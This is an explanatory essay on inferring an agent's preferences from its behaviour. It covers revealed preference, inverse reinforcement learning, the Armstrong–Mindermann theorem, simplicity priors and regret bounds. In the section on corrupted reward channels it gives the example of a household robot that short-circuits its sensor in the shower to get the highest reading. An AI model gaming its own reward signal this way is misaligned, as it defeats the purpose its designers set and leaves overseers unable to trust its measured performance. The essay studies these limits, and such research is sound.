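# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour when only certain designs are considered

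## What it means to recover a preference from behaviour

Recovering a preference from behaviour means working out what an agent is trying to bring about from what it does. The agent can be a shopper, a driver, a company or a computer program. The observer sees the agent's actions and the circumstances in which it took them, but has to infer the aim. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of people who do this, including labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, marketing analysts who study redeemed coupons, health economists who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots.

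An observer cannot tell what an agent wanted from an action alone. Someone who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, be late, or not have noticed the shop. To infer the aim, the observer needs an assumption about how agents of this kind turn aims into actions, which in practice means considering only agents built in certain ways. Researchers in economics, machine learning and agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how to model them) all study how much an observer can learn under such a restriction, and what goes wrong when the restriction is mistaken.

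An observer who only wants to reproduce an agent's behaviour can use imitation learning, which learns which action goes with which circumstance and assumes nothing about the agent's aims. Recovering a preference takes more work, but the preference also applies in circumstances that nobody has recorded. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has hardly varied, so past records hold little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that, if the estimated preferences are right, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would make most citizens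 better off, raise tax revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

### A short history

Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should therefore settle for ranking options, without saying how much more one was preferred than another. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further. He proposed to "start anew" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006) and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under his principle, which economists call revealed preference, a consumer who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first.

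*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how this principle was developed into a test. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, a consumer who has revealed that she prefers basket x to basket y should not reveal on another occasion that she prefers y to x. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 also rules out longer cycles, in which she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Both men assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption and worked out what a finite list of purchases can establish. Most economists kept Samuelson's method but did not follow him in rejecting mental states.

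Computer scientists came to the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes down a reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. The reward is easy to write for chess, but not for scrambling an egg. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. The field that grew from this, inverse reinforcement learning, now handles large models and datasets. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps and which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

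### The parts of the problem

Suppose an agent chooses tea, coffee or water every morning. Over a record so long that sampling error is negligible, it chooses tea 70 per cent of the time, coffee 20 per cent and water 10 per cent.

The *environment* consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An environment and a reward together form a Markov decision process. The drinks case has one state and three actions, and what the agent drinks today doesn't affect tomorrow's choice.

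The agent's *behaviour*, or *policy*, is the full rule for what it does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. For example, the policy includes what the agent would do if the tea ran out, even if the tea never runs out. A record of behaviour is only a sample from this rule. Many papers let the policy depend on the current state alone, which loses no generality because the state can include the history.

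A *preference* is a comparison: the agent ranks one thing above another. Numbers are a convenient way to write such comparisons down, and they come in two forms. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, according to the state and the action taken. A *utility function* gives a number to a whole history. A *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, links the two by making later rewards count for less:

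$$U = r(s_0,a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Here r is the reward, and s and a are the state and action at each step. With β at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the average of U over the histories it leads to. The *regret* of a policy under a given preference is the difference between the best policy's value and its own.

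A *design* is a fixed rule that takes a preference, and the agent's beliefs if it has any, and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a planner, covering everything rational, irrational or biased about how an agent pursues its ends. Design p applied to reward R gives policy π, written p(R) = π. A pair (p, R) that gives the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. The observer sees π and wants to infer R, but p is also unknown unless someone assumes it. The *design class* is the set of designs the observer is willing to consider.

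The most familiar design always takes the action with the highest value, and it already has trouble with the drinks. An agent that likes tea best and always takes the best would drink tea every morning. Only complete indifference between the three drinks would let a strict maximiser mix them. Econometricians reply that the agent knows things the observer does not (it slept badly, the morning is cold), so that a choice which is optimal each day looks random from outside. In much of inverse reinforcement learning the agent instead gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that, under standard settings, both stories lead to the same formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

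$$P(a) \propto e^{\lambda\, v(a)}$$

In the *noisily rational* design, or Boltzmann design, the sensitivity λ governs how strongly the agent favours better options. The two explanations for this design predict exactly the same choices, so no number of recorded choices can distinguish between them.

### Three agents with the same habits at breakfast

Suppose first that the agent is a value seeker. It likes tea best, coffee next and water least, and the more it likes a drink, the more often it takes it. This is a natural explanation, and it gives the right percentages if the agent's liking for the three drinks differs by the right amounts.

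Now suppose the agent is a value avoider: the more it likes a drink, the less often it takes it. A program with a minus sign in the wrong place would behave like this. This agent likes water best and tea least, and it too takes tea 70 per cent of the time.

An agent that acts from habit has settled into a routine of 70, 20 and 10, and its likings play no part in it. It may love coffee or have no preference at all. Habit is an ordinary explanation of what people drink, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that habituation seems partly to determine even people's *preferences* in food.

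Taking away the tea would not obviously help tell the three agents apart. The value seeker would turn mostly to coffee, the value avoider would do the same for the opposite reason, and a routine can include a rule for mornings without tea. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone acting on the agent's behalf. A host who takes the agent for a value seeker and can stock only one drink buys tea. If the agent is a value avoider, the host has picked the worst of the three drinks, and the regret is as large as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann construct close counterparts of all three agents for any behaviour to show that every preference fits every policy if the observer allows any design.

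### When behaviour fixes a preference

Given a design, a preference is *identifiable* when any two preferences that differ in a way that matters lead to different behaviour. This condition is harder to meet with a class of several designs, because agents with different preferences may behave the same way if their designs also differ. If the class contains only value seekers, the drinks record shows that the ranking is tea, coffee, water. If the class also contains value avoiders, the record fits that ranking and its reverse equally well. If it contains creatures of habit too, the record fits any ranking.

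The words "in a way that matters" exclude differences that are only differences of notation. In a process that never ends, with β at 0.9, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 50, and doubling every reward doubles every value. Neither change affects the order of the policies, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant without changing which days are warmer. Behaviour is therefore said to fix a reward function *up to* adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, meaning that it fixes everything except those two choices. The multiplier must be positive because multiplying by −1 turns the value seeker's preferences into the value avoider's. Adding a constant can also change preferences if the agent can end the process early, because a bonus for every step gives it a reason to continue.

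How much an inferred preference can differ from the agent's true one depends on what the observer will use it for. A host who can offer only one drink needs just the agent's ranking, so any numbers that put the drinks in the right order are enough. A host who wants to know whether the agent would prefer a guaranteed coffee to an even chance of tea or water also needs to know how large the gaps between the numbers are.

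### Matching, uniqueness and ownership

Three questions are easily confused here. Does any design in the class produce the observed behaviour? If so, do all the designs that produce it share the same preference? And is that preference the agent's own?

Afriat's theorem is the classic answer to the question of whether some utility function matches a set of purchases. Suppose a shopper buys two coffees in a week when coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and two teas in a week when the prices are reversed. Each week she spends 4, when the basket she bought in the other week would have cost her 2. No utility function fits these purchases, provided that some small change to what she has would always make her better off. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits a utility function meeting this condition exactly when the list contains no cycle of this kind. Without the condition, any list would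 fit a shopper who is indifferent to everything, so the test could never fail.

If no design in the class fits an agent's behaviour, that is evidence against the class, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. She looks inconsistent to an observer who records only which fruit she takes. But she is being polite, and her choices make sense to an observer who counts "taking the last piece" as a separate option.

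A preference can fit an agent's behaviour without being the only one that does. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that, by Afriat's theorem, if any utility function of the permitted kind fits a consumer's purchases, then so does one that is continuous, always rises with more goods, and has diminishing returns. Purchases under ordinary budgets can therefore never show that a consumer lacks diminishing returns. Ng and Russell found the same problem at the start of their field and called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes a given policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This is a sensible criterion, but it is chosen by the observer, so the behaviour alone still doesn't identify the reward function.

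Whether a matching preference is the agent's own depends partly on what one thinks preferences are. On the behaviourist view, which many economists hold, a preference is just a compact description of a pattern of choices, so there is no further fact for the observer to get wrong. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the opposite view, that preferences are real in the same way as electrons, which nobody observes directly but good theories need. Functionalists take a position in between. They identify a preference by its role in weighing options and prompting action, so they allow for preferences in machines, where a strict mentalist sees none. The value avoider is a problem for the pure behaviourist. If its program stores a high number for water but mistakenly selects for low numbers, it seems wrong to report that it wants tea merely because "wants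 tea" describes its choices well.

If an observer can be wrong about an agent's preferences, finding the only ranking that perfectly matches its behaviour is not enough to recover them. An observer who considers only value seekers will find exactly one ranking for the value avoider, and it will be the reverse of the true one. This is a case of *misspecification*, where the agent does not have the design the observer assumes. The observer cannot detect it from the drinks record. To rule out the value avoider, the observer needs a *normative assumption*, a claim about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot establish such a claim.

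### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When several explanations fit, scientists usually favour the simplest. Simplicity can be defined exactly as *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object. A million alternating ones and zeros have a short description because a brief loop prints them, while a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Designs and reward functions also have description lengths, so an observer can in principle compare whole decompositions by length. The measure depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, enough to write a translator from one to the other, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this amount can be arbitrarily large. Somebody could devise a language that gives a favourite decomposition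 the code 00 and all its rivals very long codes. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such tricks.

A *simplicity prior* assigns each decomposition a probability, before any evidence, that falls as its shortest description gets longer. The probability typically halves with each extra bit, so an explanation ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as probable. The observer then uses evidence to rule out decompositions that fail to produce the behaviour. But if the observer knows the whole policy, the remaining decompositions all predict it equally well, so their relative odds are still those set by the prior. The value seeker, the value avoider and the creature of habit all fit the drinks record, so their ranking depends on a few bits of program length, measured in a language the observer chose.

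## If any design is allowed, every preference fits

The creature of habit in the drinks example would follow the same routine whatever its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann turned this observation into a theorem, which they presented in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The theorem covers any agent in a very general kind of environment, and its proof is one line long.

### The theorem and its proof

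The environment has no reward function of its own. A candidate reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of state and action, and a policy π picks one action in each state. A design is any rule that turns reward functions into policies.

The observer knows the environment and the whole policy π. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption rules out a shortage of data as the source of any remaining doubt about the preference, since watching the agent would reveal nothing new. The observer's task is to find a decomposition of π, which Armstrong and Mindermann also call a *compatible* pair.

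Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a design p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the design that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π.

Another part of the theorem is that any design that can produce π from some reward function belongs to a compatible pair. This is true by definition, but it shows how little behaviour reveals about the design, since the observer can reject a design only if it could never produce the observed policy, whatever the agent wanted. A design that always takes tea can't explain an agent that takes coffee. A strict maximiser can explain any policy of this kind, because the observer can write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else.

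Excluding designs that ignore the reward rules out agents that hardly have a preference at all, but it does little to narrow down which preferences fit the behaviour. For example, a design could find the best policy for every reward function except R, and return π for R. This design responds to rewards almost everywhere, and it still pairs R with π. An observer could reject it as contrived, but would then have to define "contrived", and any definition would restrict the design class.

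Armstrong and Mindermann also put the problem in terms of probability. An observer who wants to update on behaviour needs to know how probable the policy is under each reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

Here P(p) is the probability the observer gives to each design before seeing anything. The observer needs P(p) to calculate the left-hand side, and the result depends on the P(p) they choose. The usual choice is a simplicity prior, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails too.

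### Why more environments do not help

An experimenter can learn more about an agent's preferences by changing its environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is too, but less so, and the agent passes through y when it lies on a shortest path. The agent's behaviour in one maze can't show which is true. By moving the walls, the experimenter might find that the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and gives some idea of how much.

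Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely can recover the reward function to any desired precision, apart from a harmless constant and positive multiplier. They exclude agents that are indifferent to everything, since these can behave in any way. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering direct choices between states. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. Even a large environment needs few experiments, because their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

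Every step of this procedure relies on the agent choosing what is best for it. A value avoider would go through the same experiments without any sign of trouble, and the experimenter would record its worst state as its best and vice versa.

The same problem arises with any collection of experiments. Suppose we join all the mazes into one environment, in which the first step determines which maze the agent enters. The agent's behaviour across all the mazes is then a single policy in a single environment, so Theorem 1 applies and every reward function still fits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, and a worse one than having too few experiments. Experiments become informative again once the observer considers only certain agent designs, as Amin and Singh do by assuming an optimal agent.

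### How much the observer can lose

An observer who can't learn an agent's preference might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the preference is. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on this hope in a related problem, where an agent's reward signal may be wrong. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false or the shower really is good and the reading from baking cakes is false. An observer who doesn't know the agent's design is in the same position, because the behaviour they see depends on the design as well as the reward, just as the robot's reading depends on the fault as well as the reward.

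Write $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ for the total reward that policy π can expect from state s under reward function R, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ for the most that any policy can expect. In these symbols, regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

The bound, as Armstrong and Mindermann carry it over, is

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\ \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

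Whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. For the R with the widest gap G between its best and worst policies, the observer's policy falls short of the best by some amount x, its regret. Under −R the order of the policies reverses, so the same policy has regret G − x. The two regrets add up to G, so at least one of them is G/2 or more.

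A host must order either tea or coffee for a guest whose tastes are unknown. Regret is largest, at 2, when the guest values one drink at 1 and the other at −1 and gets the wrong one. If the host orders tea with probability q, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) for a guest with these values who prefers tea and 2q for one who prefers coffee. When q is one half, both regrets are 1, which is half the maximum, and any other q makes one of them larger. A host who picks a drink without randomising risks the full 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a version of this problem that runs over time. An agent can move between two states, either of which may be the rewarding one. It protects itself best by alternating, and it then loses half the attainable value in both cases.

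The bound is for the worst case and doesn't measure how likely a large regret is. It also requires the set of candidate reward functions to contain opposites. If the host knows that every guest values tea at 0.5 or more, ordering tea risks a regret of at most 0.5, a quarter of the maximum. But this is knowledge about preferences, which by Theorem 1 the host can't have learned from behaviour alone.

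### The agent with three buttons

Armstrong gives a smaller example in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent called H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An observer controls a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. Each time the observer presses X, H switches between B(0) and B(1). After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire program, and the observer has read it.

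Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the fourth. H then presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. Armstrong offers three readings of what H wants, and they lead to different scores for the same ten turns and different advice about X:

| What H wants | What pressing X does to H | H's score out of 10 | What a helpful observer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Overrides it, like coercive brain surgery | 4 | Never presses X |
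| To press B(1) | Frees it, like release from tiresome social obligations | 6 | Presses X once, before the first turn |
| To press B(0) until X switches it, then B(1) | Changes what it enjoys | 10 | Anything, since H always scores 10 |

Nothing in H's program concerns surgery, obligations or enjoyment. Those ideas come from human life, and the program fits all three stories equally well. It also fits an agent that wants to press as many buttons as possible, no matter which, and an agent that wants nothing. One reader asked Armstrong why his three candidates were any more natural than these two.

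Another reader objected that H has no values to find, just as a retractable pen stops leaving marks when someone presses its button and nobody asks what the pen wants. Armstrong asked what something must be like before that question makes sense. The reader suggested that it should predict the consequences of its actions and try to pick those that maximise some reward, as a chess program does. This condition is sensible, but it restricts the design, so it supports the theorem. An agent that meets it can also still make mistakes. Another comment on the post had described chess programs that prefer to keep their bishops. Armstrong replied that such a program may really want to keep them, or it may want to win but value bishops too highly because of a programming mistake.

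### Is the theorem trivial?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial and their result unsurprising, and Everitt and colleagues are just as frank about theirs. The conference published the reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which disagreed about how much this mattered. One reviewer wrote that researchers already knew about ambiguity in the reward function, that existing methods perform well enough despite it, and that the paper should discuss work in economics on rationality. Another thought that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response, this reviewer raised the paper's score but still saw little novelty in the theorem, and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead. The third reviewer rated the paper's originality and significance as excellent because it gave a theoretical reason to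 model human irrationality.

The critics are right that the result isn't new. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians had shown by 1994 that even optimal choices don't determine rewards without further restrictions. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the economists Kőszegi and Rabin stated that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which situations make a person better off, is consistent with perfect rationality. They too called this a "mathematically trivial theorem".

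Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, give the example of a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death. Suppose her wellbeing depends on what she could have chosen as well as on what she gets. She may be happiest when death is her only option, less happy when she can have either and takes the cake, and least happy when she can have either and takes death. She would choose cake every time, yet she would be better off with no choice but death. Asking her whether she wants the option of cake doesn't help, because the question itself gives her that option. Kőszegi and Rabin stress that the problem remains even with unlimited data. Their ambiguity arises even though they fix the design as perfect rationality, because they leave open what a preference can be about, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's arises because they leave the design open.

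An even older precedent in philosophy is David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because if preferences are real mental states, a guest's liking for tea is a fact about the guest, and therefore an "is", even though it is hidden. Hume's argument applies when the observer calls one of the guest's choices a mistake or decides which of the guest's conflicting wishes to serve.

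The good performance of existing methods is also consistent with the theorem. An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can use any compatible pair of design and reward function, since all of them give the same policy. The regret arises when someone optimises the reward function from one pair with a different design.

The best defence of the theorem is that it makes people state the assumption their conclusion depends on. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show how much can be inferred from one modest assumption. After six heads in a row from a fair coin, a woman bets on tails, although a bet on heads would pay better. She also asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. If her liking for money and fruit does not depend on the coin, she must believe that tails is more likely, so she prefers blueberries.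 But if she simply enjoys betting on a change, she has made no mistake, and we cannot infer from her choice which berries she likes better.

Machine learning researchers have used the theorem in a similar way. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude from it that any method must either assume how people turn rewards into behaviour or learn this from cases where the rewards are already known. They do the second, training a model on behaviour paired with known rewards. They don't need to describe the design, but the people they later observe must behave in the same ways as those in the training data.

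*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people's choices between pairs of options. Let ℓ be the log-odds of choosing option i over option j, v the reward of each option, β the attention the person pays to reward, and η a default leaning towards i that has nothing to do with reward:

$$\ell = \beta\,(v_i - v_j) + \eta$$

Someone who picks i 70 per cent of the time has log-odds of about 0.85. An observer who assumes that j is worth 2 more than i, with β at 1, can set η to 2.85 and match the data exactly. A larger model or more comparisons of the same kind would not remove this freedom, so the observer needs a restriction that separates reward from attention and defaults.

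Some readers of Armstrong's post thought such restrictions were easy to find. One described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this rules out any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed, and that many such examples would rule out most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but replied that a vast number would remain, and that nobody had yet defined the natural assumptions in enough detail to make the inference work.

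## Why preferring the simplest explanation does not settle it

A preference for simplicity is the usual way around "no free lunch" theorems, under which no learning method beats any other if every possible world is equally likely. Armstrong at first thought that it might work for preferences too. Every reward function fits an agent's behaviour if the observer allows any design, but he thought the sensible ones might belong to short explanations and the absurd ones to long ones. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that the opposite is closer to the truth, and that some of the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless as accounts of what the person wants. They proved part of this claim, and most of the dispute is about the rest, which is a conjecture.

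### Three short explanations that miss the point

Suppose a commuter cycles to work on dry days and takes the bus in a drizzle or a downpour. This is her whole policy, π. People who know her would say that she likes exercise, hates being soaked, and overestimates how wet a drizzle will make her, so taking the bus in a drizzle is a mistake. Their account is the *endorsed* pair, meaning the design and reward function that people would accept as a fair account of what she wants and where she goes wrong.

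Armstrong and Mindermann set three other pairs beside it, which they call degenerate.

The *indifferent pair* combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the design from the proof of Theorem 1, which always returns π. Under this pair, the commuter wants nothing and follows her routine.

The *greedy pair* produces the commuter's policy, π. Its design takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever the commuter does in each state and 0 to everything else. In a drizzle the bus scores 1 and the bicycle 0, so the design takes the bus. On a dry day the scores are reversed, so it cycles.

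The *reversed greedy pair* puts a minus sign in front of both halves. For any design p, the design −p treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Here the bus in a drizzle scores −1 and the bicycle 0, and the reversed design looks for the lowest score, so it takes the bus too. The two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The same cancellation works for any compatible pair, so the endorsed pair also has a reversed version, in which the commuter hates exercise, loves being soaked, and reliably does the opposite of what would please her.

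None of these pairs would be useful to someone trying to help her. A helper who adopted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything. A helper who adopted R_π would make sure she kept taking the bus in every drizzle, because R_π counts everything she does as exactly what she wants. A helper who adopted −R_π would try to stop her from doing anything she now does.

### Counting the bits

A compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that. One consists of a program for π and a line that returns zero reward. Another combines the greedy design, which is the single line "take the action with the highest reward", with R_π, which is a short test that runs the program for π in the current state and returns 1 if it chooses the given action and 0 otherwise.

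The length of these additions depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the languages they consider. They list a few basic operations, such as applying a design to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into a degenerate pair, and negating both halves of a pair. A language is *c-reasonable* if each operation adds at most c bits to the description of its input. In an ordinary programming language, each operation takes a line or two of code.

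In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair compatible with π (Proposition 7). This is because applying the simplest pair's design to its reward function gives π, which can then be turned into any of the degenerate pairs. These basic operations are all that is added to the description of the simplest pair, and c must be at least as large as the number of bits they take.

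A pair (p, R) and its reverse (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits (Proposition 8), because negating either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits.

The lengths in this table are invented, to show what a simplicity prior would do with them:

| What the program outputs | Length in bits (invented) |
|---|---|
| The policy π | 10,000 |
| A degenerate pair | 10,050 |
| The endorsed pair | 10,500 |
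| The endorsed pair reversed | 10,510 |

The prior halves with each extra bit, so the degenerate pair starts out 2⁴⁵⁰ times as probable as the endorsed pair. The endorsed pair starts out only 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable as its reverse.

The two propositions justify only part of this table. They show that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest compatible pair, and that the endorsed pair is close in length to its reverse. Neither implies the 450-bit gap between the degenerate pair and the endorsed one. If the endorsed pair took 10,020 bits instead of 10,500, both propositions could still hold, and the prior would favour the endorsed pair over the degenerate one by 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Two pairs within c bits of each other can therefore have enormously different prior probabilities, even when c is modest.

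Proposition 8 is also worrying because its bound applies in both directions. It allows odds of a thousand to one in favour of the right sign, but the reversed pair could just as well be the shorter one. Many engineers write a problem as a loss to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. In a language designed around that convention, a design that seeks low numbers would be shorter than one that seeks high numbers, and the prior would favour the hypothesis that the commuter loves being soaked.

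### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved, and what they conjectured

The gap comes from Conjecture 9, which holds that the pair people would endorse for a human policy is not close to being the simplest compatible pair in a reasonable language. Nobody can prove the conjecture as it stands, because "the pair people would endorse" has no formal definition.

The first version of the paper had tried to make this step a theorem. It used a function B, which measures how far each action falls short of the action with the highest immediate reward:

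$$B(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a)$$

B is 0 in every state for the indifferent pair and the greedy pair, and −1 in every state for the reversed greedy pair. A short program can print any of these. If the endorsed reward function gives the commuter 0.6 for cycling in a drizzle and 0.4 for taking the bus, B is −0.2 in a drizzle and, if she chooses well in other weather, 0 elsewhere. For a real person, B would record every forgotten appointment and every purchase swayed by an advertisement. It would also record every trip to the dentist, because a sacrifice for later reward also falls short of the best immediate action. A table of all this looks very complex.

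Anyone with the endorsed pair can compute π and B, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest joint description of π and B. The theorem followed from the assumption that this joint description is over 5C bits longer than the shortest description of π alone, where C is a constant that covers the basic operations, as c does in the later version. The three degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than the shortest description of π, so if the assumption holds, the endorsed pair is longer than all of them.

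The theorem depends almost entirely on this assumption. One NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the factor of 5 had been chosen to make the proof work. The reviewer also pointed out that C might be large, since a single constant has to satisfy several inequalities, and that a larger C makes the theorem's requirements stricter. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

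The revised paper presents the claim as a conjecture and gives three informal reasons for it: human preferences and biases are very complicated, the endorsed pair contains more information than the policy does, and philosophers and economists have long tried to separate what people want from how they err without finding a simple method.

### Testing the grounds for the conjecture

Some readers of the paper accepted both propositions but replied that these grounds rely on the wrong comparison. The endorsed pair is surely complicated, but so is the policy π. A person's behaviour in every possible circumstance comes from an intricate brain, so even its shortest description is very long. These readers asked instead whether any program that produces π is shorter than one that does so through the person's wants and habits of thought. If the shortest program for π works by representing what she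 wants and then applying her way of pursuing it, the endorsed pair is itself the simplest. The degenerate pairs are built out of π, so they would be that program with something added.

The appeal to extra information has a similar weakness. Every compatible pair, including the simplest, contains information that the policy lacks, because every pair specifies what counts as a mistake. The greedy pair specifies that nothing does. An object can contain more information in this sense without taking longer to describe.

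A standard result about description length shows what the conjecture needs. Write K(x) for the description length of x, and K(y | x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it is given x. The chain rule, as *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) states it, is

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y\mid x) + O(\log K(x,y))$$

The last term is an error that grows only with the logarithm of the length. Let x be the policy and y a compatible pair. The pair already determines the policy, so describing both takes hardly more than describing the pair, and therefore

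$$K(p,R) \approx K(\pi) + K(p,R \mid \pi)$$

A pair is longer than the policy by roughly the length of the shortest rule that extracts the pair from the policy. For the greedy pair, that rule is very short because it only has to count whatever she does as best. The endorsed pair can be about as short only if a comparably short rule separates her wants from her mistakes, given everything she would ever do.

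Armstrong later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, writing that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy, and that normative assumptions have to supply the difference. By the chain rule, those assumptions need about as many bits as the extraction rule, but this doesn't show that the number is large. A reader objected that human behaviour is full of detail unrelated to beliefs or preferences, which a model of a person as an agent leaves out as a simplification. The reply was that "people are always fully rational" explains every detail of behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The propositions show only that such an explanation is within c bits of the simplest, not that it is strictly simpler, so the reply assumes the conjecture it was meant to support.

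The long failure to find a simple method is evidence against a short rule that people could discover and use. But description length ignores how long a program takes to run. "Search all programs up to a certain length for one that outputs π, then separate its goal from the rest" is a short instruction, but no computer could carry it out when π is a human's behaviour. If the shortest program for π consists of a goal and a way of pursuing it, a rule like this might extract the endorsed pair, and philosophers would never have found it in centuries of work. Measuring the lengths cannot settle the matter either, because no program can compute description length for every object.

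A better reason to believe the conjecture is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably isn't divided into two parts. A better theory of the mind may explain behaviour through many interacting components, none of them labelled "goal" or "error". Someone would then have to decide which components a helper should serve and which it should correct, and the program's length would give them no basis for deciding.

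### The comparison with physics

The same readers argued that the paper's reasoning proves too much. If simplicity can't identify a person's preferences, it seems that it can't identify the laws of nature either, and few philosophers of science would accept that. Physicists explain the world by combining laws with initial conditions, much as the endorsed pair combines a design with a reward function. Degenerate explanations are just as easy to build in physics. One combines an empty starting state with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and another uses the entire history as its starting state, with a law that does nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of that history.

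One answer is that physicists mostly want predictions, and a degenerate explanation that lists the right events predicts them perfectly. But physicists need to separate laws from starting conditions when they ask what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether publishing nuclear launch codes would have led to a launch. If the starting state is empty and the law is a list of everything that happened, changing the starting state changes nothing, which would imply that publishing the codes was harmless.

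The comparison with physics breaks down because an observer can test less of the explanation of a person's behaviour. Physicists see the same laws operate on many different starting conditions, and each experiment adds another, but an observer sees a person's design operate on only one reward function, the person's own. If an observer could give the commuter other people's reward functions and watch how she acted on them, inferring her design would be much more like inferring a physical law. There is also good reason to think that fairly simple laws hold everywhere in nature, and much less reason to think that a single reward function drives everything a person does.

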